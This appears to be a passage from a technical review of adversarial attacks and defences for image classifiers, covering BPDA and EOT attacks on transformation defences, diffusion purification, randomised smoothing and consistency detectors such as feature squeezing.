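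BPDA can also use a stand-in other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, another of the ICLR defences, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity doesn't fit here because the output isn't a picture, but each digit can be approximated by a function that rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.031, a CIFAR-10 network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy under the original paper's attack and 0% under BPDA.

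### Averaging over the defence's random choices

For a random defence, the attacker wants a high loss on average over the patterns that the defence might draw. If it draws pattern t with probability pₜ, that average is

L̄(x) = Σₜ pₜ · L(f(t(x)), y)

where y is the true label. The probabilities don't depend on x, because Xie's defence draws the size and position without regard to the picture. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

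∇L̄(x) = Σₜ pₜ · ∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y)

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random draws, as in the EOT attacks on printed objects. With k draws, the error shrinks as 1/√k. The error also depends on how much the gradients differ from one pattern to another, but not on the total number of patterns. Ten draws per step were enough to break a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

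This answers the claim that the attack is impossible, because the attacker never has to compute all 12,528 gradients. It also explains why attacking 21 fixed patterns failed. The attacker followed the exact gradient of the average over those 21 patterns instead of the average over all 12,528, and hundreds of such steps fitted the perturbation to those 21 alone. In one of Xie's tests, which allowed only four positions a pixel apart, Inception v3 classified 70.2% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly when the attacker prepared for three positions and the defender used the fourth. Drawing new patterns at every step gives a noisier gradient, but the noise tends to cancel out over many steps.

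Xie and colleagues had reason to doubt that the attack would converge, because it works only if a single perturbation fools the network under most patterns. In the earlier toy classifier with random weights, an attack covering 12,528 unrelated shifts would need an ε about 140 times as large as an attack on one known position. The attack on the real network succeeded at ε = 0.031, so that network's responses to different sizes and positions are presumably much more alike than the toy's. This similarity is hard to avoid, because the network has to recognise the same object at all of those sizes and positions.

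### How far the defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the conditions each paper set. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the six and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The seventh, which cleans handwritten digits with a generative model, kept 55%. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

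On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 pictures, each with a random target class. The accuracy of Xie's defence fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and every attack reached its target. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten random draws, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky draw. Their budget of 0.031, about 8 brightness levels, was slightly smaller than the ε = 10 used for the 32.8% result.

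They tested Guo's transformations on an Inception v3 model and first reproduced the original finding that the strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy at a normalised distance of 0.01 (the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the picture). This was the smallest distance Guo's group had considered. Their own attack reduced the strongest defence to 0% accuracy at the same distance, and the model again gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

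The paper also states this budget as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, but gives it as 0.005 in the results table and 0.05 in the text. The version in the conference proceedings has the same mismatch. Only the table can be right. With n pixel values between 0 and 1, the picture's norm ‖x‖ is at most √n. A normalised distance of 0.01 means ‖x′ − x‖ = 0.01 · ‖x‖, so the root-mean-square change, ‖x′ − x‖/√n, can't exceed 0.01. It equals 0.005 when the picture's own root-mean-square brightness is 0.5, which is plausible for a photograph. The figure in the text is probably missing a zero. The correct figure makes the attack more impressive, because the change is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels per pixel.

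The original measurements still hold for attackers who don't know about the transformation. Random resizing and padding will still usually restore the correct label of a picture altered with DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack to fool an undefended Inception v3. The attacks that broke these defences show that a defender can't rely on this when the attacker knows about the transformation.

### Warning signs

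Athalye and colleagues list four results that should make a tester suspect masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, although an iterative attack has every advantage.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has more information.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation don't reach 100% success. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the picture entirely.
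- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

Every defence with masked gradients that they knew of showed at least one of these signs. For example, the thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy for an adversarially trained version under its own white-box attack, but adversarial examples from a different network lowered this to 67%. BPDA lowered it to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

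The two transformation papers also contained such signs. Against total variance minimisation, the crude one-step attack left 31.4% accuracy, while the three iterative attacks left between 41.0% and 48.4%. Against random resizing and padding, the one-step attack left 32.8% and the Carlini-Wagner attack 62.9%. Those two attacks had different budgets, but the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of its perturbation, so its failure is still a warning sign. It had succeeded on almost all of the 21 patterns it was built for, so the optimisation worked but the attacker had chosen the wrong objective.

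A defence can also be weak without showing the signs. In Guo's results for cropping, all three iterative attacks did better than the one-step attack, as expected, but EOT also bypassed cropping.

Researchers still use these checks. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) propose a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. The network doesn't transform its input, but its randomness raises the same problem for testers. They mainly test it with a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, that averages gradients over 20 random draws. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

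| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 86.8 |
| Square Attack (black-box, uses only the network's outputs) | 81.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.8 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.1 |
| AutoAttack for random defences | 76.6 |
| PGD examples built on a ResNet-50 (black-box) | 70.6 |

Accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps, and Square Attack lowers it less than the white-box attacks do, as a black-box attack should. Habibi and colleagues present this order as evidence against gradient masking. The last row reverses the order, since examples built on an unrelated network did more damage than any white-box attack. The researchers acknowledge this and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further.

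They claim a lead of 5.3 percentage points over the best earlier random defence, which kept 71.3% accuracy under the same AutoAttack test. But if robust accuracy is the accuracy under the most damaging attack, the transfer result puts theirs at 70.6% at most, which removes the lead. They don't report the same transfer attack on the earlier defence, which might also do worse under it.

### The defenders' case

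Xie and colleagues stress that even the defender doesn't know which pattern the next picture will get. Athalye and colleagues kept this secrecy in their test. Their attacker knew the range of possible patterns but not the one in use, and EOT requires only the range. Keeping the range secret as well would be harder to justify, because a defender can't easily tell whether an attacker has guessed it.

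Defenders can also argue that an attack is less of a threat if it needs a lot of computation, even if it works. Averaging over ten draws makes each step take about ten times as much computation. Athalye and colleagues reply that a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. This is convincing for attacks that run on the attacker's own computer. One of their attacks on the handwritten-digit defence took 50,000 steps and still finished in under a minute per picture. It is less convincing when the attacker has to send every attempt to someone else's system, where a tenfold increase might attract attention, but that would be a reason to limit queries rather than transform pictures.

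The strongest argument for secrecy concerns quilting. After corresponding with Guo's group, Athalye and colleagues added a footnote saying that the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know the exact quilting process, but they didn't test this. A private database of patches could act like a cryptographic key, since the defender could replace it without redesigning the system. However, the patches in Guo's experiments came from ImageNet, which is public, so an attacker could draw another million patches from the same photographs and practise on those. Nobody in these papers measured how much protection would be left.

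It is also disputed whether Guo's group claimed that their defences would withstand an attacker who knows the transformation. In their comparison with adversarial training, they say they assume the attacker doesn't know it, and an attack with full knowledge breaks that assumption. But they also set out to find defences that still work when the attacker has some information about them, and they criticise rival defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. By that standard, the attack with full knowledge was the right test.

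### Pixel deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) applied the same reasoning in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. They note that attackers had circumvented earlier transformations by computing gradients through them, so they designed one with no usable gradient. It replaces about 0.1% of the picture's pixels, chosen at random, with others from a small square around each one. A denoising step then smooths the result. Clean pictures keep their labels even when the method replaces ten times as many pixels.

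Athalye and colleagues published their attacks shortly afterwards, showing that randomness and non-differentiability don't protect a defence. Pixel deflection also returns a picture very close to its input, which is the condition that BPDA needs, and EOT can average over the choice of pixels. The design gives no reason to expect it to withstand the two together. Prakash and colleagues describe their tests as white-box, but by this they mean that the attacker can see the classifier's weights. They left out PGD, saying that it doesn't scale well to large images, although Athalye and colleagues soon used it on ImageNet.

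Another weakness of the design is that it replaces pixels mostly in the background. It does this because attacks alter the whole picture, while the classifier depends mainly on the object. Prakash and colleagues criticise Luo's cropping defence because an attacker could confine the perturbation to the object, but the same attacker would also avoid most of the deflected pixels. Even attacks that ignore the defence do most of their damage through the part of the perturbation on the object, as Luo's experiments had shown in 2015.

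## Do more randomness or learned purification hold up better?

After the attacks of 2018, some defenders tried to repair input transformations by adding far more randomness, so that an attacker couldn't prepare for every case. Others used purification, which passes the picture through a generative model (a model that has learned what realistic pictures look like) to remove the perturbation. The main random defences lost most of their claimed accuracy in later tests. Purification with diffusion models lost less at first, but it also collapsed in a further test where the attacker could submit a picture several times. Randomised smoothing, which adds plain random noise, has held up because its robustness is mathematically proved, but the proof covers only small perturbations.

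### The barrage of random transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many weak defences into one, called BaRT. For each picture, BaRT picks several transformations from a pool of 25, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, cropping and colour changes. It applies them in random order with random settings. Ten transformations can be applied in 3.6 million orders, before counting variations in their settings, whereas random resizing and padding had only 12,528 patterns.

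The paper claims up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work on ImageNet, under attacks that used EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to handle transformations without a usable gradient. The group checked the gradients and found no sign that they vanished or exploded. To test its explanation of why BaRT works, the group compared the directions of successive attack steps. The average cosine similarity (ignoring sign) was 0.283 without any transformation and 0.016 with ten, so with ten transformations successive steps were almost at right angles. The group concluded that no single perturbation could fool the network under so many transformations. But an attack with very noisy or inaccurate gradients would also take steps almost at right angles to each other, even if such a perturbation existed.

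*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that the gradients were indeed the problem. In their slides, Sitawarin and colleagues give BaRT's original gain as a rise from 1.5% to 36% accuracy under attack, so the factor of 24 is largely due to the low starting point. Raff's group couldn't release its code or trained model, so Sitawarin's group rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at ε = 16/255.

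BaRT's own test had used a more elaborate form of BPDA than the identity, training a small network to imitate each transformation and taking gradients through that network. The table compares this with two alternatives by accuracy in per cent.

| Gradients used by the attacker | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Imitation networks | 52.3 | 65.3 |
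| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The imitation networks did worse than the identity function, which ignores the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels less than 11 positions away, while BaRT's crops can remove up to 50 pixels from an edge and stretch what remains. The networks were also trained on unmodified pictures, but during an attack they received pictures that other transformations had already changed. When several networks are applied in a row, their errors compound.

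The five non-differentiable transformations also appear to have added no protection. In the last row of the table, the network classified about a quarter of the pictures correctly with or without them.

### A stronger attack on random defences

BaRT might have failed only because its designers chose the settings by eye, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the best version they could. They used 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. The defence averages the network's probabilities over several transformed copies of the picture.

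Standard EOT left this defence with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, so it looked strong. The group suspected that the attack was failing because its gradient estimates varied too much from one set of random draws to the next. For well-behaved problems, the error of a gradient search after T steps shrinks roughly as

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the spread of the estimates. Once the second term dominates, halving σ is worth as much as taking four times as many steps. The researchers made three changes to the attack:

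- They averaged the logits over the transformed copies and then computed one loss, the largest wrong logit minus the true one. EOT computes a separate cross-entropy loss for each copy and averages those.
- They halved the gradient that passes through the network's main blocks relative to the gradient that bypasses them. This technique comes from transfer attacks, and it fits because a random defence is in effect a group of networks, most of which the attacker never samples.
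- They combined several running averages of past gradients, each with a different memory.

The first change probably helps because cross-entropy has a tiny gradient on copies that the network classifies confidently and a large one on the rest, so a few copies dominate each average. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. AutoAttack is the standard set of attacks that Habibi and colleagues used on their oscillator network.

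| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| EOT | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| New attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

No single change accounts for the result. With only the new momentum, accuracy on Imagenette fell to 23%, and with only the other two changes it fell to 51%. The full attack took more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas the BaRT test used only 40.

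Many papers rely on AutoAttack, so its failure matters for later claims. It normally stops attacking an image after the network's first wrong label. With a random defence, that error may be chance, and the next draw may restore the correct label. AutoAttack's special mode for random defences did even worse, leaving accuracy at 88.6%, almost the same as without an attack. A high score under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence for any random defence, including Habibi's.

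These tests used a rebuilt BaRT and a smaller dataset, so they don't measure exactly how far the original's accuracy would fall on ImageNet. But they undermine the evidence for the original, because the attack used to test it relied on the gradients that performed worst in the comparison. Ordinary adversarial training also did better than the tuned defence. Two adversarially trained networks kept 33% and 37% accuracy on Imagenette, and 45% and 47% on CIFAR-10.

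### Does retraining cancel the protection?

Applying many transformations makes clean pictures harder to recognise, so defenders usually train the network on transformed pictures. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue that this training also removes the protection.

Their reasoning is easiest to follow in the extreme case. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the network F gives the same answer for a picture and for every transformed copy:

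F(t(x)) = F(x) for every picture x and transformation t

Because F(t(x′)) = F(x′), any x′ that fools the bare network also fools it after the transformation, so the transformation no longer offers any protection. It had protected the network only because it could change the network's answer, which also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Gao and colleagues report that random defences became less effective as networks grew more invariant to them. They also found that many such defences have so little randomness that plain PGD, without any averaging, can defeat them.

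The argument is exact only if the invariance covers adversarial pictures as well as clean ones. The network sees only its training set during training, and invariance on clean pictures doesn't guarantee invariance on adversarial ones. In the earlier toy classifier, a shift left the clean score unchanged but removed nearly all of the attack's effect. How much protection training removes therefore has to be measured.

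Sitawarin's results on two datasets are consistent with the trade-off. On Imagenette, the tuned defence was 6 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network on clean pictures, and only 6% accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 14 points less accurate on clean pictures and 30% accurate under attack. But two cases with different picture sizes and budgets can't establish a trend. Guo's earlier experiments don't settle the question either, because retraining changed both the network under attack and its response to transformed pictures.

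Sitawarin and colleagues also tried adding adversarial training to the random defence. This raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 41% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6% to 9% on Imagenette. Adversarial training needs a fast attack, and the defence's randomness slows attacks down, so they could run only 50 steps per training picture.

### Purification

Song, Kim and colleagues proposed PixelDefend in 2017 on the assumption that a good generative model assigns low probability to adversarial pictures. The defence uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and replaces each pixel in turn with the most probable value within a fixed distance of the original. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced to 9%. Because the fixed distance keeps the output close to the input, an attacker can approximate the missing gradient well by treating the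 defence as the identity function.

DiffPure makes much larger changes. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming picture x:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random Gaussian noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t increases. The model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation while leaving enough of the picture for the model to rebuild it.

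The value of t is a compromise, because too little noise leaves the attack intact and too much erases the object. The ImageNet setting uses 150 of the model's 1,000 steps, which makes a about 0.79 with the usual noise schedule. The noise then has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, roughly 16 times an attack budget of 4/255.

The attacker needs a gradient through all of those denoising steps. Each step is a full pass through a large network, and ordinary backpropagation has to store intermediate results from every pass. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) measured 17 seconds and about 7 GB of memory to purify one picture at this setting, and the complete gradient calculation didn't fit on their hardware. A 40-step attack with five random draws per step needs 200 purifications per picture. Running them one after another would take almost an hour, not including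 the gradient calculations.

Nie's group computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. But this gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solution. They reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 47%. They used PGD with EOT and backpropagated directly through a version of the denoising process with fewer steps, so that it fit in memory. The shortened process doesn't have to match the original exactly, as long as its gradients are useful for the attack. Lee and Kim also proposed their own purification method, so they had some interest in the result, but 47% is still an upper limit on DiffPure's accuracy at that budget.

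In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dispute the idea behind the defence. They argue that a gradient attack on the whole system in effect attacks the diffusion model, which can then rebuild the picture as a realistic example of the wrong class. They also found errors in earlier gradient calculations and wrote software to correct them.

They also object that researchers usually purify each adversarial picture only once before counting errors, whereas a real attacker can submit the same picture again and get a new random draw. If a defence gives the correct label in 90% of draws, the probability that it is right in all of ten draws is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Kassis and colleagues report that diffusion purification collapses under corrected gradients and repeated submissions. A majority vote over many purified copies restored some accuracy, but an attack they adapted from work on deepfake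 watermarks defeated the vote too.

How many times an attacker can retry depends on the system. An account login may allow three attempts, while a moderation filter for uploaded pictures may allow thousands.

### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, combined random transformations with a vote among classifiers inside the network. The network receives a stack of copies of the picture at several resolutions, each with random noise and small random changes. Separate classifiers read its intermediate layers, and a robust rule combines their predictions so that no single layer can dominate. The defence resisted several leading attacks. Its gradients also looked meaningful, since attacks aimed at a class produced patterns people could recognise as that class.

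Later the same year, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues tested it in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and found that both the randomness and the voting rule masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques reduced accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both at ε = 8/255. Recognisable gradients are therefore poor evidence of robustness. AutoAttack hadn't exposed the problem, even though the defence appeared six years after *Obfuscated Gradients* listed the warning signs.

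### Random noise with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a picture, each with independent Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change this label, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Under the noise, the most common label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

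For example, if σ = 0.5 and a network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat", then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and a perturbation of length 0.5 moves the whole cloud by one standard deviation. The worst network for the defender has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement, 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. After the move, the boundary is 0.28 standard deviations from the centre, and the network still classifies 61% of the copies as "cat". At length 0.64, the boundary passes through the centre and the vote is tied. Any other network with the same 90% would do at least as well.

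The proof doesn't rely on gradients, and it holds even if the attacker knows the network and the noise distribution. It works because adding noise to the clean and altered pictures produces overlapping distributions of noisy pictures. In the example, after a perturbation of length 0.5, the two distributions share about 62% of their probability, so the network can't treat them entirely differently. Rotation doesn't create this overlap. The rotated copies of the clean picture all differ from those of the altered one, so a network may label all of the first group correctly and all of the second wrongly.

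Gao's trade-off doesn't apply to the certificate either. If training makes the network more accurate on noisy pictures, p_A rises and the certified radius grows.

Smoothing reduces accuracy substantially. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Cohen's smoothed version labelled 67% correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. More noise extends the radius for pictures the network still recognises, but it recognises fewer of them. Later training methods improved the trade-off. Guesmi and Shafique quote these certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, for two later versions.

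| ℓ2 radius | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 71.8 |
| 1.0 | 45.0 | 53.6 |
| 2.0 | 28.0 | 34.2 |
| 3.0 | 20.0 | 21.2 |

These radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who changes all of them by 4/255 moves an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the picture allows each value to change by only a third of one brightness level. The certificate therefore does not cover most of the attacks in the previous tables. It gives more protection against changes concentrated in a few pixels.

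The defender must also estimate p_A from samples. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). With 100 copies, that bound is 0.933 and the certified radius is at most 1.5σ. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, the radius is at most 3.8σ. Each copy needs a full pass through the network, so a certificate takes far more computation than an ordinary prediction, though predicting the label without a certificate needs fewer copies.

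Purification can make smoothing more accurate. The certificate applies to whatever runs after the noise is added, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser, for a single step, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. The diffusion model helps the classifier recognise the noisy pictures, but the guarantee still comes from the noise and the vote.

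### Newer claims without an independent test

Outside researchers tested all of the defences above that lack a proof, but the evidence for the newest ones comes only from the groups that proposed them. Guesmi and Shafique agree with the earlier results on fixed transformations. In their adaptive tests on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, JPEG compression kept 0% accuracy on all four networks, and BaRT kept between 0% and 11%. (They used five of BaRT's transformations per picture, not ten.)

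Their own defence, DRIFT, puts one of four small trained filters in front of the network, chosen at random each time. They train the filters so that the network gives the correct label but the loss gradients through different filters point in unrelated directions. An attacker who averages gradients should then learn little. The experiments also bear on Gao's argument. With filters trained only for accuracy on clean and attacked pictures, the networks kept 76–80% accuracy under attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, but only 3–10% under adaptive ones. With the extra training to separate the gradients, they kept 48–57% under adaptive PGD.

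That range depends on a weak attack. The main tests used 40 steps and five random draws per step. In the paper's appendix, the vision transformer's accuracy fell from 57.6% with five draws to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy with twenty draws was 18.5%. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, as the description suggests, an attacker could compute all four gradients at every step, which would give the exact average with less computation than five random draws.

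The theory has a similar gap, because its theorem concerns a perturbation built on one filter and tried on the others, while an EOT attacker builds it on all of them. Suppose the loss gradients through the four filters each have length 1 and are at right angles. A step of length 1 along one gradient raises the loss through that filter by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. A step of length 1 in the direction of their sum raises every loss by 1/√4, or 0.5. The attacker can still fool all four filters together, but needs a perturbation with about twice the ℓ2 norm.

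Guesmi and Shafique emphasise DRIFT's higher scores of 54–64% when PGD uses BPDA as well as EOT. However, the filters already have exact gradients, so using BPDA to replace them with the identity only makes the attack less accurate. Their comparison with DiffPure also needs care, because the AutoAttack scores they list for it, 40.93% and 43.18%, are identical to those in DiffPure's original paper and probably don't come from a new test.

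*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses transformations against a different kind of attack, called an efficiency attack. It targets vision transformers that save computation by dropping unimportant patches of a picture. The attack perturbs the picture so that the model keeps more patches and takes longer, ideally without changing the label it predicts. MOAT resizes the picture by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and saves the result as a JPEG.

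On DeiT-Small, the attack raised the computation per picture from 3.12 to 3.98 billion operations, and MOAT brought it back to 3.26. But MOAT lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 83.5% to 76.5%, and on the smaller DeiT-Tiny from 79.0% to 67.4%. The attacker in these results knew the model but ignored the transformations. Goyal and colleagues argue that the random resizing and JPEG's lack of a gradient make an adaptive attack harder, the same argument that failed in 2018. All three steps return a picture close to the original, so BPDA and EOT are the obvious next test.

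In a query attack, the attacker has no gradients and estimates them from the system's answers. Adding random noise to the input makes these estimates less reliable. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) found that such noise reduced the success rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 80.5%, with 1,000 queries per picture. An attacker with more queries could average the noise away, so the group proposes applying a fixed change to the probabilities the system returns, so that the attacker's estimate points in a misleading direction however many answers it averages.

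They tested this defence and two others that alter the output, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a vision transformer. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent, so lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | Averaging ten answers | Attack that reverses direction when stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating scores (AAA) | 21.9 | 40.5 |
| Random scaling of logits (RLS) | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0 | 30.1 |

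Averaging is a meaningful test only of the random defence, because the new defence returns the same answer every time. Repeating a query ten times gives the attacker no new information and uses up queries. Ordinary Square Attack, without either adaptation, succeeded against the new defence 33.8% of the time, more often than both adaptive versions. That is the defence's worst result, although Javeri and colleagues use 30.1% for their comparison. Nobody has yet shown what an attack designed for this defence would achieve. The defence also leaves the top label unchanged, so it can't hinder attackers who use only labels or who craft adversarial images on a substitute model.

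## How do detectors use disagreement between an image and its transformed copies?

A consistency detector runs the model on an image and on transformed copies of it, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. It doesn't need to recover the right label. The detector doesn't change the network, so clean images that pass keep their usual labels.

### Score and threshold

The model classifies the incoming picture x and k transformed copies of it, t₁(x) to tₖ(x). The detector measures how far each copy's output lies from the output for x and combines the k distances into a score. If it keeps the largest distance, the score is

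s(x) = maxᵢ D( F(x), F(tᵢ(x)) )

where F(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and D is a distance between two such lists. The detector flags the picture if s(x) is above a threshold τ.

One common choice for D is the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of the probability that has moved from some classes to others. Another is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

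D(p, q) = Σ p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. Suppose a network gives a picture 90% for cat and 10% for dog. If mirroring the picture changes this to 80% and 20%, the ℓ1 distance is 0.2 and the KL divergence is about 0.04. If mirroring swaps the two figures, the ℓ1 distance is 1.6 and the KL divergence is about 1.76. The KL divergence therefore separates large changes from small ones more sharply.

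To set the threshold, the defender scores a set of clean pictures and picks a value that few of them exceed. This requires no adversarial examples, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean pictures.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used transformations that discard detail. Reducing the number of brightness levels removes small changes to many pixels. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes large changes to a few pixels. For colour pictures, the paper added a filter that averages similar patches from a wider area. Since a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, the detector uses the largest ℓ1 distance between the model's predictions for the original image and for any of the transformed copies.

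They tested it on up to eleven attacks, with 100 pictures per attack. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean pictures in one half of the data exceeded it. None of the attackers knew about the detector. The table gives results on the other half as percentages, except for the threshold. The last four columns give the detection rates for individual attacks.

| Dataset | Threshold | Clean flagged | All attacks caught | One step | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner (ℓ2) |
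|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 4.0 | 98.2 | 100 | 97.9 | – | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 4.9 | 84.5 | 20.8 | 55.0 | 77.4 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 8.3 | 85.9 | 43.4 | 64.4 | 78.6 | 91.5 |

The thresholds show how much harder detection is on photographs than on handwritten digits. The digits are nearly black and white already, so squeezing hardly alters them, and the MNIST detector can raise an alarm when 0.15% of the probability shifts between classes. The ImageNet threshold has to be 61%, because about one in twenty clean photographs changes that much. In the half of the ImageNet data not used to set the threshold, one in twelve clean photographs exceeded it.

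The overall detection rates also depend on which attacks were averaged. Six of the nine attacks on ImageNet were versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which feature squeezing detects best. Feature squeezing did worst against the one-step attack, the crudest of the nine. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the one-step and basic iterative attacks make larger perturbations, which fits the earlier finding that large, crude perturbations survive transformation well.

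The detector doesn't always flag an image when squeezing changes its label, either. If an attack leaves the network 55% sure of a wrong label and 45% sure of the right one, and squeezing changes this to 5% and 95%, the ℓ1 distance is 1.0. This is below the CIFAR-10 threshold, so the detector misses the attack even though squeezing has restored the right label.

When comparing their detector with another, Xu and colleagues raised their threshold to match the other detector's lower false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, flagging 1.3% of clean pictures instead of 4.9% cut the detection rate from 84.5% to 61.9%. On MNIST, lowering the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.4% cut the detection rate from 98.2% to 78.8%.

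### Two ways past feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports results that looked just as strong for an early version of the detector, with 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. A month later, He, Wei and colleagues evaded this kind of detector on every picture they tried (*Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2017). They drew 100 pictures from each dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly.

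Their attack followed the gradients through both the plain picture and the smoothed copy. It left out the gradient of the copy with fewer brightness levels, which is useless, but included that copy when computing the score. It kept only pictures that were misclassified and scored below the detector's threshold. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial pictures had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so they were more consistent than the clean pictures by the detector's measure. The attack needed larger perturbations, with the average ℓ2 distance rising from 0.21 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST.

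Xu and colleagues replied by running He's attack against a better MNIST network with a much lower threshold of 0.0029. The attack still succeeded on 68% of pictures when any wrong label would do, and on 24% or 44% with a target label, depending on the target. When they also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But they seem to have clipped perturbations that the attack had optimised without a limit, and an attacker who works within the limit from the start should do better. The reply also covers only MNIST, where the threshold can be almost 400 times lower than on CIFAR-10.

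They then made the cutoff between black and white random, and the 68% fell to 17%. Designing the attack to work against three cutoffs at once brought the figure back up to about 47%. The perturbations also grew, and many of the resulting digits looked suspicious or unrecognisable.

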